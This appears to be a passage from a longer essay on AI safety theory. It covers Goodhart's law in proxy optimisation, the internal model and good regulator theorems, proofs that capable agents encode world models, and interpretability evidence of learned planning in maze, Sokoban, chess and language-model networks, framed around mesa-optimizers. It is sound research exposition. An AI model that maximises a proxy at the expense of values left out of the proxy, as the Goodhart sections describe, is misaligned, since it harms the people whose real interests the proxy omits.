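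In this model, maximising the proxy pushes every feature it omits to the lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were any higher, the system could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes, raising the proxy further.

In Neth's example, the true value is happiness plus beauty, x + y. Neither can go below zero, and limited resources require that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

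Suppose people want both happiness and beauty, and the best possible result is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and people maximise happiness alone, they end up with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This lowers the total if they started with 3 of each, but raises it if they started with 2 of each. Maximising the same proxy can therefore do harm or good, depending on the starting point.

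Neth argues that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's explanation of when harm occurs doesn't handle such cases well. Their condition guarantees harm only if the neglected features can fall far enough, and here beauty can't fall below zero. The condition also excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, although proxies can clearly fail under such measures.

He proposes two conditions instead. If the best possible outcomes always include more than the minimum of some feature the proxy neglects, maximising the proxy will miss them. If a neglected feature is above its minimum now, and reducing it to that minimum would always leave things worse than they are now, maximising the proxy will eventually be worse than doing nothing. The example meets the first condition from either starting point, but the second only when it starts from 3 of each.

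The model is also relevant to whether Goodhart's law applies to control, because it assumes nothing about how a system maximizes the proxy. A system that did so by comparing a million plans would do the same damage as one that used feedback. However, the model assumes that more of each feature in the proxy is always better, whereas a thermostat set to 20 degrees stops heating once the room reaches that temperature. A planner scored only on how close the room is to 20 degrees might be more like the systems in the model, since it could use a lot of energy to eliminate the last hundredth of a degree of error.

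Neth's results concern the long run, and they don't show when a proxy will start to do harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can predict when this will happen, and that people therefore need to limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems. Neth considers the more flexible approach of stopping when things start getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. But harm may take time to appear or may have some other cause, and people often use a proxy because they can't measure what they want.

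## Does reaching a target reliably require an internal model?

A planner needs an internal model, a part whose states track or predict the thing the planner acts on. A thermostat seems to manage without one. If reaching a target reliably always required a model, every system that is goal-directed on the convergence view would contain at least part of what planning requires, and that view would be closer to the search view than it looks. Since 1970, engineers and mathematicians have been proving theorems to roughly the effect that a model is required, but they mean different things by "model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is still surprisingly ambiguous, and that people use it for learned simulators, video generators and much else.

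### A heater with a memory

Suppose a room cools by one degree an hour for each degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. Its heater can run at any power, and warms the room by 9 degrees an hour for each degree that the room is below its target of 20. When it is 0 degrees outside, the room settles at the temperature T where heating and cooling balance:

9(20 − T) = T

This gives T = 18. The room can't stay at 20, because the error there would be zero and the heater would be off. At 18, the error of 2 degrees makes the heater replace the 18 degrees an hour that the room loses. A stronger response shrinks the error but never removes it. With 99 in place of 9, the room would settle at 19.8.

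Suppose the controller also adds a running total, z, to the heater's output. The total changes at nine times the error, so it rises while the room is too cold and falls while it is too warm. Engineers call this *integral control*. The room can no longer settle at 18, because z would keep rising. It settles at exactly 20, where z is also 20 and the original term contributes nothing. If the temperature outside drops to −10, the room cools for a while, z rises to 30, and the room returns to 20.

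A fixed setting could do the same job if conditions never changed. A heater that always supplied 20 degrees an hour, plus 9 for each degree of error, would hold the room at exactly 20 while it was 0 outside. But if a draught made the room lose heat 50% faster, the room would settle at about 19.05. The controller with a running total would bring it back to 20 without anyone adjusting the setting.

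This is the simplest case of the *internal model principle*, which Wonham and Francis (1976) established for systems described by linear equations in *The internal model principle of control theory*. If a controller corrects perfectly, and continues to do so when details of the system change, it must contain a part that can reproduce the disturbance. Once the correction is perfect, the error is zero and carries no information, yet the heater still has to cancel the heat loss, so the controller must generate the right output without an error signal. For a constant disturbance, a memory that holds one number is enough. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) calls integral control the clearest success of this theory and points out that it needs no calibration, since the size of the constant doesn't have to be supplied to the controller.

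A running total can't reproduce every pattern. If it gets one degree colder outside every hour, z has to keep rising, which takes a lasting error of a ninth of a degree. A second total that accumulates the first would remove this error. If the temperature outside rises and falls by 5 degrees over each day, the room will swing by about 0.14 degrees either way, unless the controller contains something that oscillates with a 24-hour period. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) shows that a controller following a moving target likewise needs a model of how the target moves, even without disturbances.

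The internal model principle doesn't apply to an ordinary on-off thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 21 degrees, because it never corrects perfectly. The principle also assumes that the controller can't influence the source of the disturbance, as *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) sets out. This holds for the weather, but not for drivers who react to a self-driving car. *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* describes the principle as a "mold" for many theorems, each with its own technical assumptions, rather than a single theorem. One reader of *The internal model principle*, an online explanation of an abstract version, complained that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion. The author largely agreed, but replied that the interesting claim is that real controllers meet the assumptions when they are working properly.

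It is also debatable how much of a model z is. Once the room has settled, z equals the rate at which the room loses heat. But z reaches 30 both when it is −10 outside and when it is 0 outside with a draught, so its value can't be used to distinguish cold weather from a leaky window. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) argues that the principle's definition of "internal model" is far too permissive. On Thobani's account, a model has to make predictions that represent variables in the target system and that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. The running total does guide the heater, and it tracks one quantity that matters. But it contains no prediction of how warm the room would be if the heater ran at some other power, which a planner would need.

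### What the good regulator theorem proves

Six years earlier, Conant and Ashby (1970) published a more famous result in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They hoped to show that all regulators of complex systems, the brain among them, must model what they regulate. In their set-up, a regulator and the system jointly determine an outcome, and regulation counts as successful when the outcome has the lowest possible *entropy*, a measure of how much it varies.

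The theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always does the same thing when the system is in the same state. Suppose a regulator sometimes chooses a setting that leaves the room at 20 degrees on cold nights and sometimes one that leaves it at 17. The outcomes would vary less if it always produced whichever of these temperatures is more common overall. A best regulator therefore never mixes settings that lead to different outcomes in the same state. It might mix settings that lead to the same outcome, but the simplest one uses a single setting for each state. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping".

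This is a weak sense of "model". If the same heater setting is best in all weathers, a heater that never changes its setting counts as a model of the weather. Low entropy also means only that the outcome is constant, not that it is the desired one, so a room always at 5 degrees scores as well as one always at 20. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some of the best regulators are not models, though they dismiss these as unnecessarily complicated.

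Conant and Ashby also criticise thermostats. A regulator that responds only to errors has to let an error happen first, so it can never remove all variation. A cow has a centre in its brain that generates heat when its blood cools, but only as a reserve. Usually, the cow's skin detects cold air and its nervous system responds before its blood temperature falls. The heater with a running total has the same weakness as a thermostat, because the room has to cool before z can rise.

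John Wentworth argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the title and summary of the original 1970 paper are badly misleading. People normally take "making a model" to mean reconstructing how a system is arranged from limited information about it. The paper's proof assumes that the regulator observes the system's state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. A regulator that only copied the state to its output could count as a model.

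Wentworth first changes the set-up so that the regulator receives only indirect evidence about the system's state. The simplest of the best regulators then acts as if it had calculated the probability of each state and chosen its action from those probabilities alone, but it might arrive at the same actions in some other way.

To show that a regulator must actually store a model, Wentworth assumes that it acts after a delay and keeps as little information as possible in the meantime. Suppose a caretaker reads some instruments in the morning and leaves a note for the evening colleague. Depending on the readings, the chance of frost is 10, 30 or 80 per cent. If the colleague only has to decide whether to drain the pipes, which is worth doing when the chance is above 50 per cent, the note can be a simple yes or no. But if the colleague may instead have to decide whether to cover the plants,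 which is worth doing above 20 per cent, the note must also distinguish 10 per cent from 30. With enough possible decisions, even the shortest adequate note has to record which set of probabilities the readings support. Wentworth calls the contents of such a note a model.

This is a much better argument for a model than the original, but it requires more conditions. The regulator must make the best possible decisions, receive information in at least two stages, store as little as it can, and face enough different problems later. A thermostat acts on each reading at once and always faces the same problem, so it has nothing to store for later. If a regulator didn't have to limit what it stored, it could also just keep all the readings and interpret them later.

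### Beliefs attributed by an observer

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that does cover thermostats. An observer lists every combination of a state of the agent and a state of its environment, and marks some combinations as good. The agent is a good regulator if the good combinations include a set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then attribute to each of the agent's states the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in this set.

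Suppose a room warms by half a degree every ten minutes when the heater is on and cools by half a degree when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater on when the reading falls to 19 and off when it rises to 21. From then on, the temperature is between 19 and 20.5 when the thermostat is in its "on" state, and between 19.5 and 21 when it is in its "off" state. An observer can treat these ranges as the thermostat's beliefs, because they change consistently as it acts and receives readings, much as a forgetful person's beliefs would. A person who remembered the last reading would know the exact temperature, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to discard information.

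Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator can be interpreted this way. However, the observer chooses where the agent ends, what counts as good and which set to use. The "model" in this theorem is the rule for how the room warms and cools, which the observer also supplies. The thermostat itself contains only a two-position switch.

The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state and can be described as always believing that the door is somewhere acceptable. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. For this reason they reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should always begin by building a model. The theorem therefore does little to reconcile the two views of goals. It shows that one can describe any convergence in terms of beliefs, but not how much of that description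 corresponds to anything inside the system.

### Adapting to changes in the world

Researchers at Google DeepMind have asked what an outsider could learn about the world from an agent's choices. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers agents that keep choosing well when someone interferes with their environment.

Imagine a woman who carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one half. Today it is 30 per cent, so she leaves the umbrella at home. Now suppose an experimenter who can control the weather tells her that he will make it rain with probability q, and otherwise leave the weather alone. The chance of rain becomes

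q + 0.3(1 − q)

This reaches one half when q = 2/7. If she chooses correctly for every q, she will start taking the umbrella at that point, and the experimenter can calculate from 2/7 that the natural chance is 30 per cent. He can also test whether her choices reflect what causes what. If he sets her barometer to "low" by hand and tells her so, she should ignore the reading, whereas someone who had learned only that low readings go with rain would take the umbrella.

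Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, if an agent chooses optimally after every mixture of such interventions, its choices determine the whole causal model of the variables that affect its performance. If its choices are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good choices after these interventions.

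The theorem applies only when the best choice depends on the environment and the agent's choice doesn't affect the variables that determine its success. Taking an umbrella meets the second condition because it doesn't affect the rain. Running a heater changes the temperature, so the theorem excludes thermostats, and it excludes nearly all other cases of control for the same reason. It also requires far more flexibility from the agent than steering back to a target after a push. This requirement is closer to Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, which is whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects.

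### Recovering a model from an agent's bets

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents that do affect their surroundings. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and rules that don't change. The agent can see which state the environment is in, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions. It accepts many different goals, and always makes the same choice given the same goal and history.

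Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth*, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would, where δ is its failure rate. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query the agent's policy can estimate P with an error of at most

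√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method uses goals that force the agent to bet. Suppose a mouse on ice succeeds in stepping right three times out of four when it tries. An experimenter asks it to return to the same square ten times and try to step right each time. Before starting, it must press one of two levers. One lever wins if it makes at most r successful steps, and the other wins if it makes more than r. A mouse that is good at reaching goals will press the lever that is more likely to win:

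| r | Chance of at most r successes | Better bet |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 47% | more than 7 |
| 8 | 76% | at most 8 |

The best bet changes between 7 and 8, so the experimenter can conclude from the mouse's lever presses alone that it succeeds about three quarters of the time. A mouse with a failure rate of 10 per cent could bet either way at 7, because the worse bet there wins about 90 per cent as often as the better one. This makes the estimate less precise, though longer sequences of attempts improve it.

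However, the bound falls slowly as goals get deeper. With P at 0.75 and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the error is at most about 0.065 for goals of depth 101. Reducing that bound tenfold requires goals of depth 10,001. The bound is even less informative for rare events. If P is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.0047, nearly five times P itself, so an agent could be this competent without having learned anything useful about the event.

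Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. They also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the very next step, its policy reveals nothing about the environment's transition probabilities, so a system can choose the action most likely to work without containing any information about how likely it is to work.

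### Extensions and narrower goals

Several papers in 2026 relaxed these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't fully observe their surroundings, provided the failure rate is below one half. It also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't choose randomly and can fully observe its surroundings.

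Cifuentes points out a strange consequence of his extension: an agent that sees nothing at all can be optimal for the goals used in the proof. It presses the right lever and then moves at random, which works because there is no time limit and it will eventually make every attempt the goal requires. The first choice still reveals the probability, but nothing the agent does afterwards depends on that probability. If the goals concerned what the agent observes, such an agent wouldn't need to know anything about the world. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. The blind agent would be an odd example of steering, though its policy contains an accurate model.

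*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement that an agent perform well on every goal with the requirement that it perform well on average. Suppose one bet wins 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. An agent that chooses the wrong bet with probability w has a success rate 75w per cent below the best possible. If its success rate is at most 15 per cent below the best, it chooses the wrong bet at most a fifth of the time. When the bets are almost equally good, even choosing the wrong one every time barely lowers the agent's success rate, so we can infer little about the agent from how well it does.

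Nayebi also shows when an agent needs memory. A heating controller might get a reading of 18 both after someone opens a window and after the heater breaks. If its tasks require different predictions in the two cases, and mistakes lower its performance enough, it has to retain information that distinguishes them. But Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that are irrelevant to its goals.

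The best policy for an agent with only one goal contains information about the agent's environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate that someone who starts with no idea how an environment works would learn n log₂ m bits about it from being told the best policy for a single reward function, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions in each.

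A thermostat that divides temperatures into ten bands and can turn the heater on or off in each has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible policies. By symmetry, each policy is best in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which is best provides 10 bits of information about the environment. Writing down "on" or "off" for each band also takes exactly 10 bits, so all of the policy is information about the environment. However, it specifies only which action is better in each band, not how much better. A complete description of how the room responds would need 180 independent probabilities.

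### A model that nobody consults

The theorems about bets would bring the two views of goals together if a model that an outsider can recover had to be a part the agent uses. It doesn't have to be. Imagine three mice that all place the correct bets on the ice:

- One has a table that lists the right lever for each r from 0 to 10.
- One stores the number 0.75 and uses a formula to find where the best bet changes.
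- One stores 0.75, calculates each lever's chance of winning, and presses the one with the higher chance.

An experimenter who sees only which levers the mice press would recover the same model from all three. The mouse with the table never uses the number 0.75, the one with the formula uses it without comparing any options, and only the last mouse both has a model and searches. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

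The difference would show if the ice became more slippery. Someone could update all the bets of either mouse that stores 0.75 by changing that number, but would have to change the table's entries one by one. This is a practical test for a separate model, and researchers have applied similar tests to the world models they find inside neural networks. However, Richens and colleagues warn that the test risks circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to adapt consistently to such changes nearly amounts to assuming that it already has a causal model.

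Limited memory is still a reason to expect capable agents to have more than a table. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 probabilities of the kind that Richens and colleagues recover. A table for bets on up to 100 successes in 100 attempts would need about 200,000 entries, all of which an agent could calculate from those 2,000 probabilities. Other goals would add vastly more entries. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* points out that memory limits rule out such tables in practice. This argument is persuasive for agents with many goals, but it does not follow from the theorems. It also favours the mouse with the formula as much as the one that compares its options.

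### Thermostats, trees and narrow agents

None of these results shows that an on-off thermostat needs a model in any demanding sense. It responds to the current temperature reading, tolerates some error and performs a single task. Its wiring does reflect one fact about the world, that switching on the heater warms the room, but the thermostat cannot detect when this stops being true.

Trees are harder to assess, because nobody can set a tree a series of goals and see how it bets. The internal model principle would apply to anything in a tree that returned to exactly the same level despite a lasting change in conditions. It doesn't apply to the tree's overall shape, because a tree in permanent shade grows differently from one in the sun. Virgo and colleagues' theorem does apply if the tree keeps within whatever limits an observer chooses. If it sheds its leaves before winter, for example,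 an observer could interpret its bare state as a belief that frost is possible. This belief is less trivial than the doorstop's, but attributing it to the tree doesn't show whether anything in the tree predicts frost or merely responds to shorter days.

An agent with one narrow goal may still need a lot of information if its environment is large. In Harwood and colleagues' result, the number of bits depends on the number of states and actions, and is the same whether the agent's goal is to reach one particular square or to follow a detailed ranking of them all. For 20 states and 5 actions, it is about 46 bits. The choices of an agent with many goals can specify 2,000 probabilities with some accuracy, but 46 bits are far too few to do so.

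Suppose a mouse wants only to reach some cheese and has to choose between two icy paths. If it reliably takes the better one, an observer learns which path is better, but not whether that path succeeds twice as often as the other or only slightly more often. To find out, the observer would have to change the odds or give the mouse other goals, but these tests may not yield an answer if the mouse can pursue only this one goal in this one place.

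## Do trained networks search internally?

The theorems about world models show what an outsider could work out from an agent's choices, but not how the agent makes them. Researchers have to look inside trained networks to find that out. When Hubinger and colleagues defined the mesa-optimizer in 2019, nobody had a clear example of one. Since then, researchers have examined networks that solve mazes, push boxes, play chess and write verse, and have often reported finding "planning" or "look-ahead".

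"Searching internally" can refer to four different findings. Suppose a network steers a simulated mouse, and the mouse reaches a fork with cheese at the end of the left passage.

- **Representation of future states:** activity inside the network indicates where the mouse will be several steps from now.
- **Represented goal:** part of the network keeps track of what the mouse is heading for, and changing that part changes where it heads.
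- **Comparison of alternatives:** the network represents both passages at once, and the strength of one affects what happens to the other.
- **Choice by score:** the network gives each passage a value for how well it serves the goal, and the mouse takes the one with the higher value.

A system can predict future states, store a target or compare options without doing the other two. A commuter on her usual route can foresee the next turn without considering another way home. A thermostat's dial stores a target but predicts nothing, and an image classifier scores every label without representing any future state. The 2019 definition of an optimizer requires candidates, scores and a represented objective but doesn't mention future states, so evidence that a network "looks ahead" is not by itself evidence that it searches.

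Researchers gather this evidence in two main ways. The first is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some fact from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers alter the activity and check whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

### A goal that researchers can move

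The maze network that often heads for the top right corner was an early case in which researchers located something like a goal. In 2023, Alex Turner's group found eleven channels in the middle of the network that tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of numbers laid out like the maze. When the group raised the activity elsewhere in these channels, the mouse often went to the matching place in the maze instead, and changing a single number was sometimes enough to redirect it.

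This experiment directly tests retargetability in Flint's sense. The edits were minimal, but the mouse reached the new targets less reliably, especially when they were far from the route to the top right corner. The edits moved one thing that attracted the mouse but left its attraction to the corner in place, so the network was only partly retargetable.

A sceptic can add that Turner's group changed where the network registered the cheese without changing the network's goal. Similarly, a pilot who drops a flare redirects a heat-seeking missile without giving it a new goal. To change the goal in a stronger sense, researchers would have to leave the cheese signal alone and make the mouse respond to it differently, for example by staying as far from the cheese as possible.

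The study also gave little reason to think that the network had one overall objective, and it found no evidence that the network compared routes. At a fork, the mouse's choice depended on both the number of steps to the cheese and the cheese's distance from the corner. Turner's group suspected that several impulses competed and that their strength varied with the situation, but they allowed that a simple scoring rule might also fit the behaviour.

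### Moves that have not happened yet

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes around a small walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. In 2019, Guez and colleagues designed a network for such games that has no built-in search or model of the rules and learns from reward alone. It has a memory, and the version that researchers have studied most goes through three rounds of computation before each move. Like a planner, it benefits from extra time. Its success rate rises by 4.7 per cent if it receives the first position ten times before it has to act.

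In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained an agent of this design and probed it for two facts about every square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Probes with only 160 parameters recovered both facts far better than probes given only the board. The predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the routes became more accurate during the wait.

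They then edited the planned routes, using levels they had built with both a short and a long route to the same result. They added activity that represented "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. Depending on which of the three layers they edited, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of levels when walking and in 56 to 81 per cent when pushing a box. The plans therefore influence what the agent does.

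The control results are less clear-cut than those figures suggest. Edits with random numbers of about the same size also sent the agent the long way in around 30 per cent of the walking levels, though this varied hugely between sets of random numbers. Bush and colleagues made the 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 hand-made designs. They also hold that a planner must evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences, but their evidence that the agent does this was mostly a collection of examples in which a planned route ran into a problem and changed.

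The best-known evidence from chess comes from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest engine built around a neural network. The full engine uses the network to guide a search through possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without that search. On its own, the network sees a position once and gives a probability for each legal move. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't.

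In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network's activity at h4 affected its choice of the knight move. They ran the network on each puzzle and on a copy with a small change, such as an extra piece, that spoiled the solution. Then they copied the activity at a single square from the second run into the first. Doing this at the square of the player's second move cut the odds of the right first move enough to lower a 50 per cent probability to 13 per cent. Doing it at the most sensitive of the ordinary squares would have lowered that probability only to about 37 per cent.

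One component of the network often carried information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Setting one of its numbers to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind in the network, cut the odds of the right move by a factor of at least 4.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other components followed the moves of a particular piece. When the later move was a rook move, blocking the rook components from carrying information away from that move's destination seriously harmed the network's performance in most puzzles, while blocking those for other pieces had little effect. A probe could read the player's second move from the network with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent from a network with random parameters.

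These results are good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them, at least in positions chosen because they require looking ahead. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to take a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues examined only the best line of play and state that they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

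Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced the effect further, to the seventh move counting both sides, though the signal there was faint. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might have learned that a rook able to reach a square like h4 usually wins against a trapped king. The activity at h4 would then reflect a familiar pattern rather than the result of working through the moves.

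### Rival lines and rival routes

To look for signs that the network compares alternatives, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, each of which the network chose about half the time. Disturbing the square of the first move in one line made the network favour the other. Disturbing the square of the player's second move often had the same effect, which suggests that the network looks some way ahead along both lines.

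Part of this effect is arithmetic, though, because the probabilities of all the moves add up to 1. Anything that weakens one line makes the other more likely, even if the two don't interact inside the network before the final step. The experiment is good evidence that both lines are present in the network, but weaker evidence that one affects the other.

Work on a newer Leela network suggests the same. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks the network's computation down into features, many of which respond to something a chess player would recognise, such as the squares a rook defends. For each of the two most likely moves in a position, the paper identifies the 100 features that most influenced the move's probability. On average, the two sets had about 13 features in common. They shared only about three when the network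 strongly preferred one move.

Switching off a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than features for the rival move. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network works on the candidate moves in parallel. It seems to process each move separately more than it compares them. The network does combine the results at the end, when it turns a number for each legal move into a probability. But an image classifier does the same with its labels, so this step alone doesn't show that the network searches.

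The Sokoban network gives much clearer evidence of comparison. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plans of another network of the same design without training a probe. Of its 96 channels, 59 carried routes, with separate channels for moving up, down, left and right. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the success rate by 58 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by about 10 per cent.

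To build a route, the network uses some connections to start short pieces of path at the boxes and at the targets, and others to lengthen each piece a little in every round of computation. When a path runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back from the wall and erases the last few steps, so that another path can grow from an earlier square. When two paths would push a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other until only one remains.

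Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good routes. Both were active at first, but within a couple of steps the slightly stronger one had shut down the other. When they cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. They also strengthened the path-building connections by a factor of 1.4, and the network solved a level on a 40-by-40 board although it had trained only on 10-by-10 ones. Few studies of trained networks explain a mechanism well enough to improve it in this way.

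The network's layout makes this kind of planning unusually easy to learn, because the network has a memory cell for every square of the board and each move affects only neighbouring squares. Taufeeque and colleagues found the main mechanisms in four other networks they trained, but all had the same design. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but say it is unknown whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

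### What decides between the candidates

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the Sokoban network's activity along a route doesn't record the route's length, even though the training reward includes a small penalty for every step. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route is finished first. Suppose a path grows by one square per round from each end. A route of six squares joins up after three rounds and a route of ten squares after five, by which time the shorter route is already suppressing the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this finding to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

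The researchers conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. They compare the activity along a route to a value function, an estimate of how good each action is, because targets strengthen the activity, obstacles weaken it and the network selects the route where it is strongest. They are right on a loose reading of the 2019 definition, since the network produces candidate routes, discards those that hit walls and settles on one that gets a box to a target.

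A strict reading also requires an objective that the network uses to score the candidates. The strength of the activity is an odd score, because it leaves out the penalty for each step and, when two routes are equally good, is stronger in some directions than others. Water poured into a maze also reaches the exit by the shortest route first, but nobody would say that it had scored the routes. A separate output estimates future reward, probably by counting the squares on the planned path, but this estimate is used in training and doesn't determine the moves.

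Choice by score is easier to find in a system whose designers built it in. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict a chess move's chance of winning, using about 15 billion estimates from Stockfish, a leading engine that does search. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, but only 2299 against other programs. Most positions in its games were new to it, so it can't have memorised the answers.

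People often cite this program as playing grandmaster chess without search. It generates no positions beyond the next move, so in that sense it doesn't search. But to choose a move, it runs the network once for each legal move, typically about 30, and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. The complete program therefore compares candidates by score, even though each run of the network scores only one.

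The program can also pick high-scoring moves without following a plan. In a winning position, many moves score close to 100 per cent, and the program has no record of why it chose its last one. It may begin one forced checkmate, switch to another, and end up drawing, so Ruoss and colleagues had to consult Stockfish when the top five moves all scored above 99 per cent.

Their results don't show what happens inside the network. Jenner and colleagues note that it resembles Leela's in design and strength, so it may have learned look-ahead too. Among networks with the same number of parameters, those with more layers generally played better, up to about 16 layers. Look-ahead carried out over successive layers could explain this, but so could more elaborate heuristics.

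Leela's network makes some mistakes that a simple search would avoid. In one position studied by Lin and colleagues, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 29 per cent and gave a pawn capture 36 per cent. Any program that tried each legal move and checked for checkmate would have found the winning move. When Lin and colleagues removed one of White's pawns, which had no part in the mate, the probability of the winning move rose to 92 per cent. They traced the original low probability to features that gave too much weight to defence.

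In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied and worked out which move it would have played if its computation had stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the right move first at some earlier layer but not in its final output. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave much the same results on these puzzles as on puzzles the network solved, so the look-ahead was still working. The later layers increasingly favoured safe play, while 87 per cent of the puzzles required a sacrifice.

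To test whether caution was the cause, Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activity in one late layer to make the network respond less to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 72 per cent of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment made it solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved. They also recreated the search that supplies the network's training targets. This search put 93 per cent of its weight on the right moves, so the training objective would not have rewarded the mistake.

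The network has a second output that estimates who is winning. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, that output scored the position after the right move higher than the position after the network's chosen move. A program that ran the network on just those two positions and compared the scores would nearly always have played the right move. By itself, the network had information about the future and a way to score positions, but it didn't use those scores to choose its move.

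This also raises Rajcic and Søgaard's problem of telling similar goals apart. A network that passes up a winning sacrifice might be aiming to win safely, or it might be aiming to win but have a habit of caution that interferes. The second description fits better here, since the network's own estimate gives the quiet move a lower chance of winning. But the need to choose between these descriptions suggests that no single objective governs the output.

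### A rhyme chosen in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku often looks for a rhyme before it reaches the end of a line of verse, even though it writes only one word, or part of a word, at a time. They gave it a first line that ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green".

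The planned word is a future state, because the model has not written it yet. It also works as a small goal, since changing it changes the words that lead up to it. Two candidates were active at once, but the experiment doesn't show how the model chose between them or whether it scored them. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that explanations of this kind hold only for the prompt researchers tested them on, whereas their own analysis of connections applies to every position the Sokoban network receives. The goal also lasts for only one line, so the model may have no plan for the rest of the poem.

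| System | Future states | Represented goal | Comparison of alternatives | Choice by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze network | not shown | position of the cheese | not shown | not shown |
| Sokoban network | yes | target squares, where routes begin | yes, between routes | only if strength of activity counts as a score |
| Leela's network without its search | yes, in hard puzzles | not shown | parallel lines, with little sign of contact | moves get scores, but caution can override look-ahead |
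| Chess transformer trained on Stockfish | not tested | not tested | by the surrounding program | by the surrounding program |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing a couplet | yes, the last word | the last word, for one line | two candidates present | not shown |

### Where the system ends

Language models now do much of their work in writing. Suppose someone asks an agent for the cheapest train that arrives before noon. The agent calls a timetable tool, writes down three trains with their prices and arrival times, rules out one that arrives at 12:20, and books the cheaper of the other two. All four findings, including the rule for choosing, are in the text, so researchers can read them without a probe.

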